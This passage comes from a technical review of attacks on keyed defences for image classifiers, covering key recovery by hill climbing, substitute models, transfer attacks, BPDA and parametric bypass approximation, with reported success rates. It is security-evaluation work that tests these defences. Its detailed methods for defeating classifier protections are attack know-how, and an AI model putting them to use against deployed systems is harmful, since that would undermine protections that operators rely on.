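In the earlier example of a 2 × 2 greyscale block, the secret pattern for bit flipping was (0, 1, 1, 0). Suppose the attacker starts from (1, 0, 1, 0), which has the first two entries wrong and the last two right. Swapping the first two corrects both, so the model's accuracy should go up. Swapping the last two instead would make all four entries wrong, so the accuracy should go down.

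With 48 entries there are 48 × 47 / 2 = 1,128 pairs, so ten rounds take 11,280 accuracy measurements, or about 1.44 million classifications. That is equivalent to fewer than 29 passes over the CIFAR-10 training set, without gradients. The defender used 200 passes, with gradients, to train the model.

The search works only if a partly correct key gives partly correct results. This is normal in a keyed classifier, whereas ciphers are designed so that a key with one wrong bit decrypts a message to noise. *Attack on a PUF-based Secure Binary Neural Network* (2025) recovers a 256-bit key by trying 0 and then 1 for each bit and keeping whichever gives higher accuracy, which takes 512 measurements instead of 2²⁵⁶. A stronger version tries every combination of several bits at once, because the right value of one bit can depend on its neighbours. LINAC is better protected against this search because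 its seed goes through a random number generator, so two seeds that differ in one bit give unrelated encodings. But an attacker could search directly for the small network's starting weights, as AprilPyone and Kiya's attacker searched for the permutation. Rusu and colleagues' brute-force test did not cover this, because it tried only seeds.

MaungMaung and Kiya measured how much accuracy the model loses when the key is slightly wrong. They started from the correct key for 4 × 4 blocks and changed one entry, or swapped two for shuffling. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 9.68 percentage points for bit flipping, 5.17 for FFX encryption and 1.79 for shuffling. In a batch of 128 images, that is about twelve images for bit flipping and two for shuffling. With 8 × 8 blocks, all three losses were below 0.35 points, or less than half an image, so a search using such a small batch would be guided mostly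 by noise.

Shuffling is also harder to break by hill climbing, because a smaller share of swaps improve the guess and the attacker needs more of them. For bit flipping, a random starting pattern already has about 24 of its 48 entries right. Of the 576 swaps that change the pattern, about 144 correct two entries at once, and twelve such swaps are enough to reach the secret pattern. For shuffling, a random permutation has, on average, one entry right. Fewer than 50 of the 1,128 possible swaps move another entry to its correct position, and the attacker needs about 44 good swaps to reach the secret permutation.

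### Whether shuffling and FFX encryption resisted

After ten rounds, AprilPyone and Kiya's attack success rates were 77.76% for bit flipping, 3.70% for shuffling and 3.27% for FFX encryption. They concluded that the last two were still resistant. For bit flipping, they added that each model has its own key, so the attack does not generalise to other models. An attacker can still repeat it on each model, which takes far less work than training the model.

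The conclusion about FFX encryption did not last. In the 2021 paper, the two researchers ran one round of the same kind of search on 4 × 4 blocks and measured the model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 images under the estimated key. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Transform | Right key | Average wrong key | Estimated key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block pixel shuffling | 92.58 | 20.23 | 25.66 |
| Bit flipping | 93.41 | 12.67 | 37.44 |
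| FFX encryption | 92.29 | 18.38 | 80.97 |
| Shuffling and bit flipping | 92.37 | 12.11 | 14.53 |
| Shuffling and FFX encryption | 90.71 | 12.31 | 15.04 |

FFX encryption had the easiest key to estimate. MaungMaung and Kiya attribute this to the same property that makes the password irrelevant, since the search only has to find which positions are unencrypted. Yet the 2020 attack succeeded only 3.27% of the time. Either the search ended on a poor key, or it found a good one that PGD could not exploit, because encryption scatters neighbouring pixel values and leaves no useful gradient. The 2020 paper does not give the accuracy under its estimated keys, so there is no way to tell which happened. Reporting that accuracy and running the same attack with the true key would settle the question. If the attack fails even with the true key, its failure is not evidence of how well the key is hidden.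 The evaluator should then try changing only the pixels that the estimated key marks as unencrypted, where the gradient is intact.

For shuffling, the low figure shows only that a weak search failed. One round raised accuracy barely five points above that of a random key. The search accepts a swap only if it brings an immediate gain on 128 images, so it can get stuck where no single swap helps, and sampling noise can hide a swap that does. The loss would guide the search better than accuracy, because it changes even when no image changes class. Other standard remedies are using larger batches, trying several random starts and occasionally accepting a bad swap. For bit flipping, MaungMaung and Kiya describe selecting each position independently with probability one half, in which case the secret pattern need not select exactly 24 positions. Swaps never change the number selected, so their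 search usually could not have reached the exact key. It should also have flipped single entries. The combined transforms held up best, but that result comes from the same search.

A further experiment shows how poorly the number of keys predicts the outcome. AprilPyone and Kiya (2021), in *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model Using Feature Maps*, moved the shuffling from the image to the intermediate values inside the network. When they shuffled after the first convolution, there were 256! keys, and one round of swaps found a key that gave 20.17% accuracy. After the third group of layers there were 1,024! keys and the estimated key gave 50.13%. After the fourth and last group there were 2,048!, and it gave 89.30%, against 95.21% for the right key. The search did get more attempts in the last case, about 2.1 million pairs compared with 32,640. But position probably matters as well. So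 little of the network remains after the last group that each correct entry can improve the answer almost independently of the others, which is ideal for hill climbing. (The attacker in this test knew which layer was shuffled, an assumption that the two researchers call a worst case.)

Even if the key is too hard to guess, an attacker may be able to break the defence without it. Rusu and colleagues' attacker defeated shuffling without recovering the permutation, and the attacker in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (2026) extracts working weights from a shuffled language model without learning its permutation.

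### The inverse-transformation attack

An attacker with an estimated key can also add adversarial noise to the transformed image, which is the network's input. He transforms the image with that key, adds the noise, and then reverses the transformation to get an ordinary image that he can submit. Under bit flipping, for example, a pixel value of 200 becomes 55. If he raises it to 63 and flips it back, he gets 192, a change of −8, which is still within the budget.

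AprilPyone and Kiya ran this attack with the keys from their ten-round search. It succeeded 78.22% of the time on bit flipping and 3.87% on shuffling. They call the success rate "still very low" for both, which is wrong for bit flipping. They report no figure for FFX encryption, because the noise became clearly visible and they found no valid adversarial examples. This is expected, since a small change to an encrypted value can decrypt to a completely different pixel.

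These results are almost identical to the 77.76% and 3.70% from ordinary PGD with the same keys because shuffling and flipping only move values or reverse their direction. Taking a PGD step on the transformed image and then undoing the transform gives the same result as taking that step on the original image. For these two transforms, the inverse-transformation attack is therefore equivalent to ordinary PGD, and an evaluator should not count the two as independent tests.

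### Which searches need the weights

An attacker searching for a key must be able to test his guesses. If he has the weights and some labelled images, he can do this privately, as often as he likes. Rusu and colleagues' brute-force test, AprilPyone and Kiya's batch search and all the hill climbing above assume that he has them. Only the search that uses one image at a time does not.

AprilPyone and Kiya say that only an attacker with the weights can use hill climbing. That is true if the provider applies the key itself, because the attacker then cannot try a wrong one, but not if users send a key with each request. Suppose the attacker wants to know how the model responds to an image scrambled with a permutation of his choice. He picks any key, applies the reverse of its scrambling to the scrambled image, and submits the result with that key. The service's scrambling undoes the reversal,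 so the network receives the image he wanted to test. The full ten rounds would take about 1.44 million queries, which a provider could notice or limit, while a 2 × 2 block with bit flipping would take at most 118,272. The attacker would still have no gradients, but he could train a substitute model under the key he had found.

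## Training substitute models and choosing among them

An attacker who cannot find the defender's key can choose his own and use it to build a working copy of the defence. The secret step prevents him from computing gradients on the defended model, but he can compute them on the copy. He then relies on the attacks he builds there also working on the defended model, which is called transfer.

### The own-key procedure

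1. Draw a key at random, in the same way as the defender would.
2. Transform the training images with that key and train the published architecture on them with the published settings. The copy should end up about as accurate on clean images as the defended model.
3. Run an attack such as PGD on the copy. The gradient has to pass back through the attacker's own transform to the original pixels, because the budget applies to those.
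4. Submit the altered image, unscrambled, to the defended model, which scrambles it with the secret key. Then work out the attack success rate.

In the earlier example of a 2 × 2 block, the defender's permutation moved an extra 8 on the second pixel to fourth place, but the attacker's permutation might move it to first. The attack works only if the same change to the original image does harm in both arrangements.

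To train a substitute model, the attacker needs about as much computing power as the defender used, but not the defender's weights or any answers from the defended model. For LINAC, that meant 1,000 passes over the CIFAR-10 training images, with a separate small network encoding each image.

### What own-key substitutes achieved

AprilPyone and Kiya ran this test on their three transforms with 4 × 4 blocks. Tanaka, Echizen and Kiya (2022), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Examples between Encrypted Models*, repeated it for shuffling with AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks. APGD-CE and APGD-T are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size; the first raises the ordinary loss, and the second pushes the image towards particular wrong classes. FAB looks for the smallest change that fools the model. Square tries random square patches without using gradients and keeps those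 that raise the loss. Rusu and colleagues trained ten copies of LINAC, each under a different key. Both later tests allowed changes of 8/255, and AprilPyone and Kiya's apparently did too. The LINAC success rates below are converted from robust accuracy and cover only images that the model classified correctly before the attack.

| Defended model | Own-key substitutes | Attack | Success rate, % |
|---|---|---|---|
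| Shuffling (AprilPyone and Kiya) | 1 | Probably PGD | 5.07 |
| Bit flipping (same) | 1 | Probably PGD | 1.49 |
| FFX encryption (same) | 1 | Probably PGD | 6.41 |
| Shuffling, enlarged images (Tanaka and colleagues) | 1 | APGD-CE | 25.84 |
| Same | 1 | APGD-T | 15.28 |
| Same | 1 | Square | 15.79 |
| Same | 1 | FAB | 0.27 |
| LINAC (Rusu and colleagues) | 1, the best of ten | Four attacks pooled | 12.0 |
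| Same | 10 | Four attacks pooled | 18.7 |

AprilPyone and Kiya describe their substitute in two sentences and do not give its clean accuracy, so a reader cannot tell whether it was a good copy. Even so, against shuffling and FFX encryption it did better than the stolen weights. PGD through the defender's real network under an arbitrary key had succeeded 3.30% and 1.96% of the time. A stolen network that receives wrongly scrambled images gets only about one in five right, so its gradient mostly shows how to confuse an already confused model. A substitute that works under its own key has a more meaningful gradient. (Bit flipping went the other way, with 4.64% for the stolen weights.)

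Tanaka and colleagues also report success rates between 99.81% and 100% when source and target had the same key. The source and target were probably the same trained network, which would make this a direct attack, because FAB scored 99.81% here but never got above 2.51% when it had to transfer to another model. The gap between these rates and 25.84% therefore may not show that the key accounts for nearly all the protection. The missing control is a second network trained separately with the defender's key.

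Their images also differ from everyone else's because they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 to fit a network that expects larger pictures. Each original pixel became a patch seven pixels wide, so a 4 × 4 block covers about a third of the area of one original pixel. Shuffling inside that block mixes the colour channels but destroys almost no shape, so their 4 × 4 scramble is much weaker than the one AprilPyone and Kiya tested.

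### One key or several

An attacker can use several keys either by combining their gradients into one adversarial image or by making a separate image for each key and checking whether any of the images works.

AprilPyone and Kiya took the first approach with 30 keys k₁ to k₃₀, moving at each PGD step in the direction of

$$\sum_{i=1}^{30} \nabla_x L\left(E(P(x, k_i)), y\right)$$

They appear to have used the stolen network E throughout. This did better than PGD under one arbitrary key against FFX encryption, but worse against shuffling and bit flipping. FFX encryption may have differed because each key leaves half the positions unencrypted, so about 15 of the 30 gradients treat any given pixel as unencrypted and can agree with one another.

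Averaging over keys comes from expectation over transformation, a method for attacking defences that draw fresh randomness for every input. It suits those defences because the attacker wants an image that works on average over the defender's draws. A keyed defence uses one fixed key, so averaging targets a model that the defender isn't running. It can still help if different keys have similar effects. Hu and colleagues' attack, which drew a new key at each PGD step, did serious damage to one round of their scrambling. An obvious improvement would be to sum the gradients of several trained substitutes, each with its own key. Neither AprilPyone and Kiya nor Rusu and colleagues report trying this.

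Rusu and colleagues took the second approach. They attacked each of their ten copies separately and counted an image as robust only if the defended model withstood every attempt. Attacking one copy reduced LINAC's robust accuracy to about 82%, and attacking all ten reduced it to 75.64%. Nearly all of the further drop came from Square, under which accuracy fell from about 83% with one copy to 75.91% with ten. Under PGD it fell only from about 88% to 87.32%, so the PGD examples from different copies mostly fooled the model on the same few images. Square makes random choices, so some of its improvement may come from having ten tries. Running it ten times on one copy with different seeds would measure that effect.

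The choice of key seems to have made little difference. Rusu and colleagues trained copies under the ten keys that gave the defended model its highest accuracy in their brute-force search. The copies differed by only half a point, and the top-scoring key did not produce the best copy. Rusu and colleagues did not train copies under unselected keys for comparison.

### Copies with a usable gradient

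The Square attack, which needs no gradient, beat the gradient-based PGD on every faithful copy of LINAC. That usually means something is wrong with the gradient. To differentiate LINAC, the attacker has to backpropagate through the 320 updates that fit the small network to the image, and Rusu and colleagues suspect that this makes the gradient vanish or explode.

BPDA, the attack that defeated the earlier filtering defences, was made for steps like this. Write g for the step that has no usable gradient and f for the classifier behind it. The attacker computes z = g(x) exactly, takes the gradient of the loss at z, and applies it to x as though g were not there:

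$$\nabla_x L\left(f(g(x)), y\right) \approx \nabla_z L\left(f(z), y\right)\Big|_{z = g(x)}$$

Suppose g rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16, so that 100 becomes 96. Moving the 100 by one step still gives 96, and the true gradient is zero. With BPDA, the attacker calculates which way to move the 96 to raise the loss, then moves the 100 that way. After a few steps, the value crosses a rounding boundary and the output changes. In an evaluation with BPDA, two keyless defences that compress each image as a JPEG had robust accuracies of 0.61% and 2.26%.

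LINAC obstructs BPDA because the attacker cannot run g without the key, and because g turns three colour channels into 256, so the identity cannot replace it. Rusu and colleagues got round both obstacles by changing the copy. They trained a classifier, under a key of the attacker's choice, on the small network's final output instead of its middle layer's activations. This output is an imperfect reconstruction of the image's colours. It looks like the original image, so BPDA works on such a copy.

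Attacks using a single reconstruction-based copy reduced LINAC's robust accuracy to between 62% and 65%, compared with 75.64% for attacks using ten faithful copies together. The reconstruction-based copy imitates the defence less accurately, but the attacker can follow its gradient.

### Sources that ignore the defence

Rusu and colleagues also attacked LINAC using three models unrelated to it. One was an ordinary undefended network. The other two were publicly available networks, one adversarially trained against changes of 8/255 in the L-infinity norm and the other against changes of 0.5 in the L2 norm. The table shows LINAC's robust accuracy in per cent, pooled over four attacks (PGD, a multi-targeted PGD that aims at the wrong classes in turn, Square and AutoAttack). LINAC's clean accuracy was 93.08%.

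| Source of the adversarial examples | Models | Budget 8/255 (L-infinity) | Budget 0.5 (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 1 | 81.91 | 86.06 |
| Own-key copies of LINAC | 10 | 75.64 | 83.48 |
| Adversarially trained, L-infinity | 1 | 54.97 | 79.42 |
| Reconstruction-based copies | 10 | 51.17 | 71.89 |
| Adversarially trained, L2 | 1 | 39.20 | 71.92 |
| All of these together | 23 | 37.04 | 68.41 |

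At a perturbation limit of 8/255, attacks built on one downloaded model did far more damage than attacks built on ten faithful copies of the defence. Attacks built on the best single copy left 81.93% accuracy, compared with 81.91% for those built on the undefended network. Reproducing the defence therefore gained the attacker nothing, although it took about twice as much computation as ordinary training.

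The result for the downloaded model held at more than one LINAC setting. Rusu and colleagues varied how long the small network trains on each image and attacked each version with PGD from the L2-trained model. Robust accuracy was 49.01% with 5 passes over the pixels and 35.90% with 50. Longer fitting preserves more of the image, which raised clean accuracy from 85.74% to 95.87% but also preserved more of the adversarial perturbation.

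The pooled figures assume that an attacker can try 92 versions of each image, one for each pairing of the 23 models and four attacks, and succeeds if any of them works. At 8/255, an attacker who can submit only one version would do best with PGD on the L2-trained model, which left robust accuracy at 44.06%. The other 91 versions lowered it by only seven more points.

Block pixel shuffling did no better against attacks made on models that ignored it. Rusu and colleagues trained a classifier with 4 × 4 shuffling that reached 97.03% accuracy on clean images. Adversarial examples at 8/255 reduced its accuracy to 60.65% when made on an undefended model, and to 30.61% and 21.17% when made on two adversarially trained models. The last figure corresponds to an attack success rate of about 78%, and the attacker need not know that the defence exists. AprilPyone and Kiya's substitute, trained with the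 attacker's own key, succeeded 5.07% of the time against the same transform, though on a different network.

Tanaka and colleagues got an even more lopsided result but drew the opposite conclusion, that encryption weakens transfer. With APGD-CE, examples from an undefended ResNet18 (a common convolutional network) fooled the ResNet18 with 4 × 4 shuffling 99.29% of the time, compared with 25.84% for examples from the own-key substitute. The same undefended-model examples fooled an undefended ResNet50 slightly less often, 97.08% of the time. The figures support the conclusion for larger blocks, where success fell to 56.04% with 16 × 16 shuffling and 24.37% with 16 × 16 FFX encryption. For small blocks, they support it only if the attacker uses a less effective source, such as the own-key substitute. In the other direction, examples from the shuffled network fooled the undefended one at most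 11.66% of the time.

Transfer also depends on the source model's architecture. Adversarial examples made on the same undefended ResNet18 fooled VGG16, another convolutional network, 54.39% of the time, but fooled a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, only 32.16% of the time. A gray-box attacker knows the defended model's architecture and should use it for the undefended source.

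### Choosing the attack

Attacks that work well on their source model can transfer badly to other models. The table shows LINAC's percentage robust accuracy at 8/255 when Rusu and colleagues used one source model at a time. The ranges cover their ten copies.

| Attack | Undefended | Adversarially trained, L2 | Own-key copy | Reconstruction-based copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 85.99 | 44.06 | 88.05–88.29 | 69.15–71.57 |
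| Multi-targeted PGD | 84.57 | 56.08 | 89.36–89.70 | 67.53–69.24 |
| Square | 85.12 | 52.66 | 83.06–83.60 | 82.47–82.98 |
| AutoAttack | 92.77 | 70.29 | 92.99–93.21 | 91.21–91.63 |

AutoAttack came last in every column. It achieved nothing from an own-key copy, which is strange because the suite includes Square, and Square alone removed about ten points. The likely reason is that AutoAttack was built to test a model directly, and one image that fools the model is enough for that purpose. Once one of its attacks has succeeded on the copy, there is no reason to run the others on that image or to push it further past the decision boundary, whereas PGD keeps raising the loss for all its steps. The AutoAttack image may then fail on a different model, like the Carlini–Wagner examples in Taran and colleagues' tests.

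Tanaka and colleagues avoided this by running the four attacks separately. APGD-CE transferred best in most of their tests, and FAB, which is designed to stop at the boundary, hardly transferred. An evaluator using AutoAttack for transfer should also run the attacks separately.

(Rusu and colleagues' pooled AutoAttack figures are also hard to square with the single ones. Each reconstruction-based copy cost the model less than two points, so ten of them could remove at most about 17 if they only added errors. The reported figure for all ten is 59.40%, a loss of almost 34 points. Either the attacks also corrected many images that the model had got wrong, or the two sets of figures were not counted in the same way.)

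Some attacks are designed specifically to transfer between models. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran seven attacks on an undefended ResNet50 and tested the resulting images on three other undefended networks. At a perturbation limit of 4/255, PGD succeeded 2.8% of the time and the best of the others, OPS, 14.3%. At 16/255, the figures were 6.2% and 71.9%. OPS is one of a family of attacks that repeatedly transform the image as they run, so that the result depends less on the details of one model. None of the three tests of keyed defences described above used such an attack, so their transfer figures probably understate what a well-equipped attacker could do.

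### Whether robust models make better sources

The adversarially trained models were the best single sources against both LINAC and block shuffling. Three recent studies examined whether this holds in general, and their results seem to conflict. None of them included an attack on a keyed defence.

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* reports that a source model's robustness has little effect on how well its attacks work against other models. It ranks 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under a direct attack, picks one at random from each tenth of the ranking, and uses these ten as sources for nine attacks on all the others. For every attack, the correlation between the source's robustness and its success was between −0.5 and 0.5. But with only ten sources, a correlation has to be above about 0.63 or below about −0.63 to differ significantly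 from zero at the 5% level, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

It also compares only defended models with one another. The same work clearly shows that whether a defended source is better than an undefended one depends on the target. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, and Wang and colleagues also compared defended and undefended sources. The table gives the target's errors on ImageNet, in per cent. "Ordinary" models have no adversarial training or other defence.

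| Study | Budget | Ordinary source, ordinary target | Robust source, ordinary target | Ordinary source, robust target | Robust source, robust target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Trade-Off* | 4/255 | 57.43 | 32.38 | 30.04 | 32.56 |
| Awad and colleagues | 16/255 | 67.12 | 73.42 | 51.91 | 86.84 |
| Wang and colleagues | 4/255 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 0.4 | 5.8 |
| Wang and colleagues | 16/255 | 6.2 | 78.5 | – | – |

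The rows are based on different sets of images. *On the Trade-Off* includes images that the targets misclassify without any attack (24.22% for ordinary targets and 28.34% for robust ones). An ordinary source therefore added less than two percentage points to a robust target's error rate. Wang and colleagues use only images that every compared model classifies correctly, so their error rates start from zero.

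In all three studies, a robust source is better against a robust target. Against ordinary targets, *On the Trade-Off* finds ordinary sources far better, with an even wider gap on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, whereas Awad and colleagues find robust sources slightly better.

Two differences in the studies' designs could explain their results. Awad and colleagues allowed changes of 16/255, four times the budget in the other study. Wang and colleagues warn that changes this large can ruin the image for any model, so that errors no longer show a shared weakness. In their own PGD tests, a robust source reached 78.5% at 16/255, while a test at 4/255 with a robust and an ordinary ResNet50 gave 5.6%. The source models also differed, so the budget may not explain the whole gap.

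The second explanation is the strength of the adversarial training. Awad and colleagues trained their robust models against changes of only 2/255, whereas *On the Trade-Off* took its models from RobustBench, a public collection of the most successful defences. A lightly trained model may stay similar enough to ordinary models that attacks built on it also work well on them. Otherwise, Awad and colleagues made the cleaner comparison, because they trained the same four small architectures with and without adversarial training and tested each against the same sixteen larger targets. *On the Trade-Off* covers many more models, but its robust and ordinary source models differ in many ways besides adversarial training.

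*On the Trade-Off* recommends that the attacker match the defender, using a defended source model against a defended target. This advice is ambiguous for keyed defences. LINAC and block shuffling are defences, but neither model has had adversarial training, so they could also count as ordinary networks with an unusual input. If they do, the study predicts that an ordinary source will do best on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but Rusu and colleagues found that a robust source did better against both. Until someone repeats the comparison on more keyed models, an evaluator should try both ordinary and robust sources, including a robust model trained with a small perturbation budget.

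### How a substitute test can look reassuring

An attack can have a low success rate against the defence simply because it fails on the substitute. One of the seven attacks that Wang and colleagues tested, AWT, had a transfer rate of zero when it had to produce a chosen wrong label at 4/255. It also had a success rate of zero on the model it attacked directly, so there were no successful examples to transfer. An evaluator should always report the attack's success rate on the substitute and the substitute's clean accuracy. AprilPyone and Kiya give neither for their own-key test. The omission matters most for FFX encryption, whose gradient may be useless even to someone who has the key.

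Success against the substitute doesn't guarantee success against the defended model either, as FAB shows. Averaging over several attacks hides how well the best one works. Tanaka and colleagues' four own-key results average 14.3%, but an attacker would use APGD-CE and get 25.84%.

The rules of the test can also lower the attack's measured success rate. Wang and colleagues recommend small budgets, chosen wrong labels and images that all the models classify correctly. These restrictions are sensible for their purpose, which is to find out why examples transfer, but less suitable for measuring risk. OPS succeeded 71.9% of the time at 16/255 when any wrong answer counted, and 11.7% when it had to produce a chosen one. Most attackers of a classifier would accept any wrong answer. Using only images that every model classifies correctly also favours the defender, because these tend to be easy to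 classify.

Against all 23 sources, LINAC's robust accuracy was 31 points higher under the L2 budget than under the L-infinity budget.

Finally, a low attack success rate is hard to interpret unless the same attacks have succeeded elsewhere. Rusu and colleagues ran their evaluation on defences without a key and reduced two of them, which simplify the image with principal component analysis, to 0.02% robust accuracy or less, which shows that the attacks worked. A tester can check a substitute attack in a similar way by submitting the same adversarial images to an undefended model and to a classifier with 4 × 4 block shuffling. Images made on a downloaded source model already fool that classifier most of the time at a perturbation limit of 8/255.

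## Fitting a replacement for the secret transform when the weights are known

An attacker who has stolen the classifier's weights lacks only the step that scrambles its input. In parametric bypass approximation (PBA), an attack by Rusu and colleagues, the attacker trains a small function to replace that step. PBA reduced the robust accuracy of block pixel shuffling to zero. It was also their most damaging attack on LINAC, although LINAC still classified about a third of the test images correctly at a perturbation limit of 8/255.

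### How the attack works

The attacker leaves the stolen network E exactly as it is and puts a new function h in front of it, with adjustable parameters ψ. The published design tells him what shape of input E expects, which is an ordinary three-channel image for shuffling and a 256-channel one for LINAC. He takes N labelled images (xᵢ, yᵢ) from the public training set and adjusts ψ until the combination classifies them well:

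$$\psi^* = \arg\min_{\psi} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\left(E(h_\psi(x_i)), y_i\right)$$

L is the loss that the defender used to train E with the secret transform fixed. The attacker instead keeps E fixed and adjusts the replacement transform, h. This gives him a complete model, E(h(x)), which Rusu and colleagues call the bypass classifier. He can run and differentiate every part of it, so he attacks it with PGD or any other method and submits the resulting images to the defended model.

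The formula does not contain the key. The attacker also doesn't need to query the defended model, because the labels come with the dataset and he computes E's outputs himself. The weights guide the fit because E classifies well only if its input roughly resembles its training inputs, so the loss falls as h learns to produce such inputs.

Unlike BPDA, PBA has to approximate the transform on the forward pass as well as its gradient. Rusu and colleagues point out that earlier attempts to do this against defences without a key gave attacks that were much weaker or did not work at all. PBA's approximation may do better because the attacker fits it to the particular network under attack.

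### The assumption that changed

In 2018, Taran and colleagues thought that hiding the output of the secret transform P would keep an attacker from training a "bypass" mapper to replace it. They evidently had in mind ordinary supervised learning, which would require pairs of an image x and its scrambled version P(x, k). In PBA, the attacker needs only pairs of images and labels, which are public.

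The attacker still needs E, which Taran and colleagues assumed he would not have. Without the weights, he has no network to freeze and no gradient for training h. PBA therefore does not refute their claims about their own attacker, but it does refute the idea that hiding the internal values is enough, because an attacker who has the weights does not need those values. AprilPyone and Kiya gave their attacker the weights, so PBA is a fair test of their defence.

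A defender can respond by keeping the weights secret too, but then the key is no longer the only secret. The weights also don't meet Carlini and colleagues' requirement that a secret be easy to replace.

### Block pixel shuffling

Shuffling only moves values around, so a single linear layer can reproduce it exactly. In the earlier example, the permutation v = (3, 1, 4, 2) turned the 2 × 2 block (10, 200, 60, 130) into (60, 10, 130, 200). As a matrix, that is

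$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 10 \\ 200 \\ 60 \\ 130 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 60 \\ 10 \\ 130 \\ 200 \end{pmatrix}$$

The attacker does not know which entries of the permutation matrix are ones. He starts from the identity matrix, which leaves the block unshuffled, and lets training adjust all sixteen numbers. The first row starts as (1, 0, 0, 0) and might pass through (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0), which outputs 35, the average of 10 and 60. No permutation can produce that value, but the network can still process it as a pixel, and the attacker can calculate whether moving further in the same direction would lower the loss.

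The hill-climbing search had no such intermediate steps, because it could only swap whole entries. With PBA, every image helps to correct every entry at once. If W is the matrix, x_b the values in block b, and g_b the gradient of the loss with respect to that block after the transform, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \sum_b g_b \, x_b^{\top}$$

The sum runs over all blocks because the defender uses the same permutation in each. A CIFAR-10 image has 64 blocks of 4 × 4 pixels, so one pass over the 50,000 training images gives 3.2 million blocks for fitting a single matrix.

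For AprilPyone and Kiya's 4 × 4 colour blocks, the attacker fits 48 × 48 = 2,304 numbers, whereas an attacker trying keys one by one faces 48! of them. The number of keys has no bearing on the cost of the fit. (Rusu and colleagues describe their version as permuting the "pixel positions" in a block and do not give the size of their layer. If each pixel's three colour values moved together, there were only 16! keys, about 2.1 × 10¹³. A linear layer can represent either version.)

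They trained the layer for 300 passes over the data, compared with 1,000 for the classifier. They used no bias terms and a low initial learning rate of 0.001, which they found kept training stable. The table compares the bypass with the models that ignored the defence, using the shuffling classifier's robust accuracy in per cent. "Pooled" combines PGD, multi-targeted PGD, Square and AutoAttack.

| Where the attacker made the examples | PGD, 8/255 | Pooled, 8/255 | PGD, L2 0.5 | Pooled, L2 0.5 |
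|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 69.17 | 60.65 | 92.92 | 90.41 |
| Adversarially trained, L-infinity | 39.05 | 30.61 | 87.54 | 85.29 |
| Adversarially trained, L2 | 31.19 | 21.17 | 77.80 | 69.00 |
| Bypass classifier | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The L2 columns are more worrying for anyone judging a defence, because a tester who had run four attacks from three source models would have reported 69% robust accuracy when the true figure was zero.

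AprilPyone and Kiya's attacker had everything PBA needs, but used the weights only to try out keys, never to train a replacement for the secret transform. The attacker's success rates against shuffling stayed below 6%. The two sets of results come from different networks, but that is unlikely to explain a gap between 6% and 100%.

Rusu and colleagues did not try PBA on AprilPyone and Kiya's other two transforms. For bit flipping, the layer would need bias terms, because 255 − p is −p plus a constant. FFX encryption is not linear, but the network makes little use of the encrypted values, so a layer that passed on the unencrypted values and blanked out the encrypted ones might be good enough. Anyone testing those transforms should run both attacks.

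### LINAC

Rusu and colleagues replaced LINAC's secret transform with a convolutional layer that takes a 3 × 3 patch around each pixel and outputs 256 channels. The layer has 7,168 parameters, including biases. They trained it for 100 passes, a tenth as many as the defended classifier, and didn't need to encode any images. Encoding roughly doubles the computation needed for training, so training this bypass took at most about a twentieth of the computation needed to train one own-key copy.

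The bypass classifier scored 95.35% on clean test images, and PGD reduced its robust accuracy to 0%. The stolen network therefore has no resistance of its own to small changes, so any protection LINAC gives must come from the transform. Many of the examples that fooled the bypass classifier still failed against the defended model. The table gives LINAC's robust accuracy, in per cent, against these examples and against examples made on the best public source, the L2-trained model.

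| Attack | Bypass, 8/255 | Public model, 8/255 | Bypass, L2 0.5 | Public model, L2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 44.05 | 44.06 | 66.93 | 74.19 |
| Multi-targeted PGD | 46.75 | 56.08 | 67.85 | 84.81 |
| Square | 48.59 | 52.66 | 74.70 | 79.31 |
| AutoAttack | 68.34 | 70.29 | 73.10 | 80.83 |
| Pooled | 35.32 | 39.20 | 61.23 | 71.92 |

At 8/255, PGD lowered robust accuracy by the same amount, to within a hundredth of a point, whether the attacker used a downloaded model or the stolen weights. With all four attacks pooled, the stolen weights lowered it by about four points more. Under the L2 budget, the pooled difference was nearly eleven points. One bypass was also slightly more effective than all 23 earlier source models together, which had left robust accuracy at 37.04% at 8/255 and 68.41% under the L2 budget.

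PGD beat Square on the bypass but not on the own-key copies. Rusu and colleagues take this as evidence that PBA largely removes the problem of unreliable gradients, although the attacker is still differentiating through the fitted replacement rather than the secret transform.

The pooled figures correspond to attack success rates of 62% at 8/255 and 34% under the L2 budget, among images that the model classified correctly before the attack. An attacker with the weights could achieve at least these rates. Rusu and colleagues describe only one design of bypass for LINAC and give no figure that pools its examples with those from the 23 other models. Pooling them could have lowered the robust accuracy but not raised it. They call what they measured only "apparent robustness".

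### Why a working bypass need not resemble the transform

The PBA objective rewards only correct labels on training images, so h need not produce the same output as the real transform or respond in the same way when a pixel changes.

The LINAC bypass could not have copied the transform even with unlimited training. Each of its outputs depends only on the three colour values of nine neighbouring pixels, whereas each output of the real transform depends on the whole image, because the small network trains on every pixel before the defender reads its activations. The clean accuracies also suggest that the two differ. The bypass classifier scored more than two points higher than the defended model did with the right key, probably because the convolution keeps detail that LINAC discards.

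Two models can agree on the data and disagree under attack, as an invented example with one-pixel images shows. Suppose dark images, with values from 20 to 60, belong to class A, and bright ones, from 180 to 220, belong to class B. The defended model switches from A to B at 150 and the bypass classifier switches at 100, so both classify every image correctly. An attacker who may change the value by up to 50 can raises an image from 60 to 110, which fools the bypass classifier but not the defended model. For an image at 180, he would conclude that no attack can succeed, because the bypass classifier's boundary is 80 steps away, but the defended model's boundary is only 30 steps away. In an image with 3,072 values, the bypass classifier can also mislead him about the direction in which to change them, which doesn't happen with a single pixel.

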